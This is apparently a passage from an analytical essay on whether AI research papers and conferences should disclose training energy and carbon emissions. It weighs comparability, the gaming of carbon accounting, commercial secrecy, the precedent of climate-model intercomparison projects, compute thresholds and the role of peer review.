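Comparing methods is a weaker reason to report carbon than to report energy, because emissions also depend on the grid. If a new method cuts the example run's electricity from 15,667 to 12,000 kWh, it saves 23 per cent wherever it runs. The emissions saved are about 1.5 tonnes on the example's grid and 73 kg in Quebec. The poster, however, likens giving energy without carbon to giving an accuracy score without naming the test set.

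Chiu also argues that such regional differences make results hard to compare, but readers can compare electricity use instead. A group deciding whether it can afford to repeat an experiment needs even less information, only the processor model and GPU-hours.

Mozafari justifies disclosure differently, as part of research integrity, like an ethics statement or a data availability statement. On this view, researchers owe the public an account of their emissions even if it doesn't help anyone repeat the work. This is the better argument for reporting carbon emissions, although it rests on a judgement about what researchers owe.

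### Outside estimates and totals for the field

Authors have data that outsiders must estimate, as Google's correction of the "five cars" figure showed. GPT-4 is a more recent example, because OpenAI has not published its training emissions. *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, a blog post by Masley that criticizes how people discuss the subject, cites estimates from about 5,200 to 15,000 tonnes. Raza and colleagues give a range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. OpenAI could replace these estimates by stating the actual figure in one sentence, but a conference rule would not have required it to, because the company published the GPT-4 technical report itself rather than through a conference.

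If conferences asked papers to report only the hardware, hours and region, this would provide much of the benefit of disclosure with little extra work, since outsiders can usually make a rough estimate of the footprint from those.

Routine disclosure would let researchers add up the emissions of a whole field, which they can't do from partial disclosure because authors who volunteer a figure may differ from those who don't. For example, groups with clean electricity have less reason to withhold their figures.

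### Does recording a cost reduce it?

McGinness and colleagues believe that researchers who have to publish their emissions will do research that pollutes less, just as people who write down what they eat may improve their diet. Patterson and colleagues hoped in 2022 that published emissions would make researchers compete on more than model quality. Neither paper tests whether disclosure has these effects.

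The little evidence from AI is discouraging. Meta reported training emissions of 539 tonnes for Llama 2 in 2023 and 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.1 a year later, a 21-fold increase. Disclosure didn't prevent this increase, though emissions might have risen more without it. Raza and colleagues predict that redundant computing would fall by 30 to 50 per cent if impact accounting became a community norm, and compare this to the effect of reproducibility checklists. Those checklists changed what authors reported, but they are not evidence that authors used less computing.

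Evidence from other fields is mixed. Raza and colleagues cite research that found voluntary carbon disclosure programmes had little effect on emissions and that companies often joined for reputational reasons. They also cite a 2014 study as evidence that public disclosure can shift behaviour, but the study measured companies' market value, so it shows an incentive to cut emissions rather than actual cuts.

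Compulsory disclosure has a better record. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied British listed companies, which have had to publish their emissions since 2013, and found that these companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. A 2025 Cochrane review found that calorie labels led people to choose meals with 1.8 per cent fewer calories, or about 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal.

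Diners can read the label before ordering, and companies that report every year can improve, but researchers report a paper's footprint after the electricity has been used. An earlier forecast, for instance in a grant application, is more likely to change a decision. Raza and colleagues want funding agencies to require an environmental impact statement for compute-heavy proposals, which may do more to reduce emissions than a line in the finished paper.

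### Rough figures and extra work

Some of the strongest doubts about comparing footprints come from people who favour reporting them. Bashir and colleagues write that different accounting choices can make comparisons between models "meaningless". Chiu replies that even imperfect data reveal tenfold differences, but most of a tenfold gap between two papers can come from differences in what they count.

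The objection that energy measurements are inaccurate is much weaker for comparisons within a single paper. Suppose one method uses 100 kWh and another uses 80, and researchers measure both on the same machine with a tracker that reads 25 per cent low. They will report 75 and 60 kWh, and the saving is still 20 per cent. A conference could therefore ask authors who claim an efficiency gain to measure their method and the baseline on the same hardware.

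For figures used across papers, Bashir and colleagues suggest starting with what a laboratory can report now: the final run, the power of the whole system, published estimates for hardware manufacture, and the grid's annual average carbon intensity. Authors would also list what they left out and roughly how large it was. Anything that requires better records or a common rule could come later.

Disclosure takes extra work, which researchers in *FAIR+S* found hard to justify without incentives or formal requirements, particularly when the footprint seemed irrelevant to their results. CVPR acknowledged three weeks before its deadline that some authors would not have time to gather detailed computing data. If a full statement took two hours, statements for the 5,285 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would have taken about 10,600 hours, or six years of full-time work for one person. Requiring statements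 at submission would add several times as many hours for rejected papers.

Raza and colleagues reply that reporting under their system would be voluntary and coarse estimates would be acceptable. But they acknowledge the criticism that voluntary standards can become requirements in practice once conferences or funders adopt them. They argue more convincingly that most of the work of reporting is reconstructing what happened months earlier, which a group can mostly avoid by using a logging tool from its first experiment.

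### Unequal grids and older hardware

Researchers rarely choose their national grid, so Mozafari argues that any judgement of a footprint should separate what they control, such as the model's efficiency, from what they don't. Chiu proposes that papers report electricity use alongside carbon emissions and calculate those emissions using a shared reference grid, which removes the effect of location.

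Neither the reference grid nor the dual figures remove the effect of old equipment. A group with A100s would need about 50,600 GPU-hours for the example run. If each GPU and its share of the host drew 0.5 kilowatts, the IT energy would be 25,300 kWh, almost twice the 13,056 kWh that the H100s use. The group that can't afford newer chips would appear about half as efficient, even though its method is the same. Readers therefore need to know the processor model before they compare electricity totals.

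### Gaming

Once people judge a paper by its footprint, its authors have a reason to lower the reported number without using less electricity. Carbon figures offer more ways to do this than energy figures. In an essay for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, David Patterson of Google quotes a colleague as saying that "Energy is physics, but emissions is accounting."

Patterson's figures show how much reported emissions depend on the accounting method. In 2023 Microsoft's emissions were 8.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 0.4 million by the market-based one. Certificates bought separately from the electricity covered 53 per cent of its energy. Google's emission factor for the same year was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method, 135 by the market-based one, and 212 if clean power had to come from the same grid in the same hour. Patterson recommends the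 hourly method, which suits Google because it already organises its purchases that way, but the three figures differ regardless of which method he recommends.

Moving a job to a cleaner grid is harder to judge. Bashir and colleagues consider it a legitimate way to cut emissions, while Mozafari discourages "grid shopping" that only relocates them. The answer depends on spare capacity. Running a job in Quebec instead of Iowa avoids emissions if the Quebec data centre has idle machines. If it is full, the new job may push another one to Iowa, leaving total emissions unchanged.

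Authors can also count only part of a project's compute. According to a copy of CVPR's form attached to a workshop paper by Lundqvist (2026), authors with several models should report the compute for the strongest one. That is sensible for comparing methods, but a reader could mistake the figure for the whole project's compute.

*Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* proposes a way for people who rent machines to check for omissions. If a cloud provider attributes 10 tonnes to a laboratory but the laboratory's own estimates for its jobs add up to 7, the method spreads the missing 3 tonnes over the jobs so that overheads are counted. The paper concludes that providers' reports are still too coarse and inconsistent for this to work. Until they improve, a reviewer can at least multiply the stated GPU-hours by a plausible power draw and see whether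 the total makes sense.

### Commercial secrecy

A reported footprint can help competitors work out how a company built its model. From the example run's 13,056 kWh and the type of GPU, a rival could infer about 15,360 GPU-hours and, at a typical utilisation, 2.2 × 10²² operations. If the rival also knew that the model had 3 billion parameters, it could divide the operations by six times that number to get the number of training tokens, 1.2 trillion. CVPR let authors withhold computing data for reasons like this.

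However, outsiders already estimate how much electricity companies use to train models. Masley cites Epoch AI's estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours. Meta publishes GPU-hours for its Llama models and still competes. A company could also keep details from rivals by combining the electricity used for the final run and for experiments, then rounding the total to one significant figure, since a rival could not separate the two. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to publish a rough figure than to publish none.

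### Small footprints, large totals

Masley compares training emissions with travel to an AI conference. He estimates that training GPT-4 emitted as much as 38 full flights from San Francisco to Australia, and that people travelling to NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney would fill about 50 planes. His figures work out to about 1.3 tonnes per seat. At that rate, the 9.4 tonnes from the example run and its experiments would equal about seven seats, and the 2.49 kg that McGinness and colleagues report for their study would equal about 1/500 of a seat.

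Research papers also use little electricity compared with commercial training. If every paper at NeurIPS 2025 had used as much as the example project, the total would be 124 gigawatt-hours, or 40 per cent of the estimate for training Grok 4 alone. Most papers use far less than the example project.

Raza and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection, that data centres use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. They point to rapid growth and argue that early action costs less than later repairs. This is a reasonable case for watching the industry, but it gives a student with one GPU little reason to calculate a footprint. A better reply for research papers is that a method tested on one GPU may later run on thousands, so an accurate measurement of its efficiency can matter even if the original experiment used hardly any power.

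Masley also complains that people report the footprint of training without its benefit. Comparing a training run with one person's flights makes it look extravagant, though hundreds of millions of people may use the model. He divides 80,000 tonnes, his rough figure for a current leading model, by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets 89 grams each. Dividing by users is fair for a product, but most research models have few or none. The division also leaves the total unchanged, and the total determines the effect on the climate. A paper can address Masley's complaint by stating the footprint next to the result the training produced.

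Finally, efficiency may not reduce total consumption. Raza and colleagues describe a rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads people to do more of it. Their example is QLoRA, which can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. If such a method needed a tenth of the electricity per model but people fine-tuned twenty times as many models, total consumption would double.

How often this happens in AI is uncertain. Patterson and colleagues reported in 2022 that machine learning had stayed below 15 per cent of Google's energy use for three years, and predicted that training emissions would eventually shrink. Raza and colleagues cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double between 2024 and 2030, but concede that nobody has firmly established a rebound. Demand might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains. The possibility of a rebound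 is a reason to report total electricity use as well as electricity per example or token.

### The precedent from climate modelling

Climate scientists have already tried to standardise this kind of reporting. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run an agreed set of simulations. CMIP (2026) describes a growing tension between demand for more detailed experiments and their rising cost.

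During the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, some climate modelling centres volunteered data on their computing, which Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024) analysed in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*. *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects* (Palomas, Utrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8 of 45 institutions gave complete data. Their emissions came to 1,692 tonnes, but one of the eight reported zero because it bought electricity on a green tariff. Voluntary reporting left most contributors out of the total, even in a field that studies the climate.

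A task team for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) now asks climate modelling centres for a shared set of measurements, including those for tuning and discarded runs. Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards standardised metrics of performance, energy and carbon footprint for CMIP experiments* that the aim is to compare models consistently across different supercomputers. The centres have a natural functional unit, one simulated year of climate.

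That still leaves the boundary open. Palomas and colleagues calculated the emissions for one simulated year of a high-resolution model, which occupies 475 computers in Barcelona for a day:

| What the figure includes | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power above the idle level | 5.8 MWh | 848 kg |
| All power during the run | 10.3 MWh | 1,502 kg |
| The above, plus hardware manufacture | 10.3 MWh | 2,469 kg |

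The energy column excludes cooling, while the emissions figures include it. The task team gives priority to power above the idle level, but Palomas and colleagues recommend counting all power, including idle power. Their rule is better for a footprint, because if every centre subtracted idle power, no report would include it.

AI conferences can copy the climate-modelling project CMIP's practice of counting discarded runs, but little else. CMIP coordinates a few dozen centres that run the same experiments. A large AI conference accepts thousands of papers on unrelated tasks, many from companies or groups using rented machines, and has no common unit of work like the simulated year. The closest match is a shared benchmark, where every entrant performs the same task. Its organisers could require entrants to report electricity use on common hardware much more easily than a whole conference could.

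### A size threshold

Limiting full disclosure to large projects would answer several objections at once. Chen and colleagues' survey of language-processing papers lacks GPU-hours, so this example uses invented figures for 1,000 papers:

| GPU-hours per paper | Papers | Total GPU-hours | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 70,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 800,000 | 26% |
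| 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 65% |

A threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours would require full statements for 100 papers and cover 91 per cent of the computing. At two hours each, the statements would take 200 hours, instead of 2,000 if every paper needed one. Even if the 20 largest projects had used only 20,000 GPU-hours each, the threshold would still cover 82 per cent. The conference could estimate the remainder by requesting statements for a random one in twenty of the smaller papers, which would add 45 statements.

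The threshold should apply to the whole project. Chiu proposes full reporting for "large runs", but a laboratory that trained twenty models for 2,000 GPU-hours each would use 40,000 GPU-hours without any large run. Kilowatt-hours would also be a fairer unit than GPU-hours, since an hour on an old chip uses less electricity. At the example run's rate, 10,000 GPU-hours correspond to about 10,200 kWh.

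Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry involvement were more common among those with the most GPU capacity, even after allowing for year, venue and topic. Requiring disclosure only above a compute threshold would therefore put most of the work on the groups best able to do it. Those groups also have the most to keep secret, so the rule would need to accept rounded totals.

### Peer review and phased adoption

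Most proposals keep the footprint out of acceptance decisions. CVPR went furthest by hiding its form from reviewers. This protects authors who rely on dirty grids or old chips and removes a reason to cheat, but it also prevents reviewers from catching errors. Raza and colleagues would instead have reviewers consider environmental impact when they judge work that relies on scale, which would again disadvantage those authors and restore the reason to cheat. Chiu's suggestion that reviewers flag efficiency claims without energy data is a better compromise. Reviewers would check that the measurement exists and is plausible, but wouldn't mark a paper down for high energy use.

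Chiu would introduce reporting in three stages. Conferences would first add optional fields, then publish aggregate statistics, and finally require full reports for large runs. CVPR has already tried the first two stages for computing data. The response to CMIP's voluntary survey suggests that a long optional stage for energy would yield little data.

Raza and colleagues also propose a gradual introduction, but they include a step that Chiu's plan lacks. Before anyone adds impact labels to models, common training software would offer emissions tracking by default, and cloud providers would include carbon and water data in their job summaries. If a conference waited for this step before requiring energy reports, authors would only have to copy a number from a log, which would largely answer the objection that reporting takes extra work.
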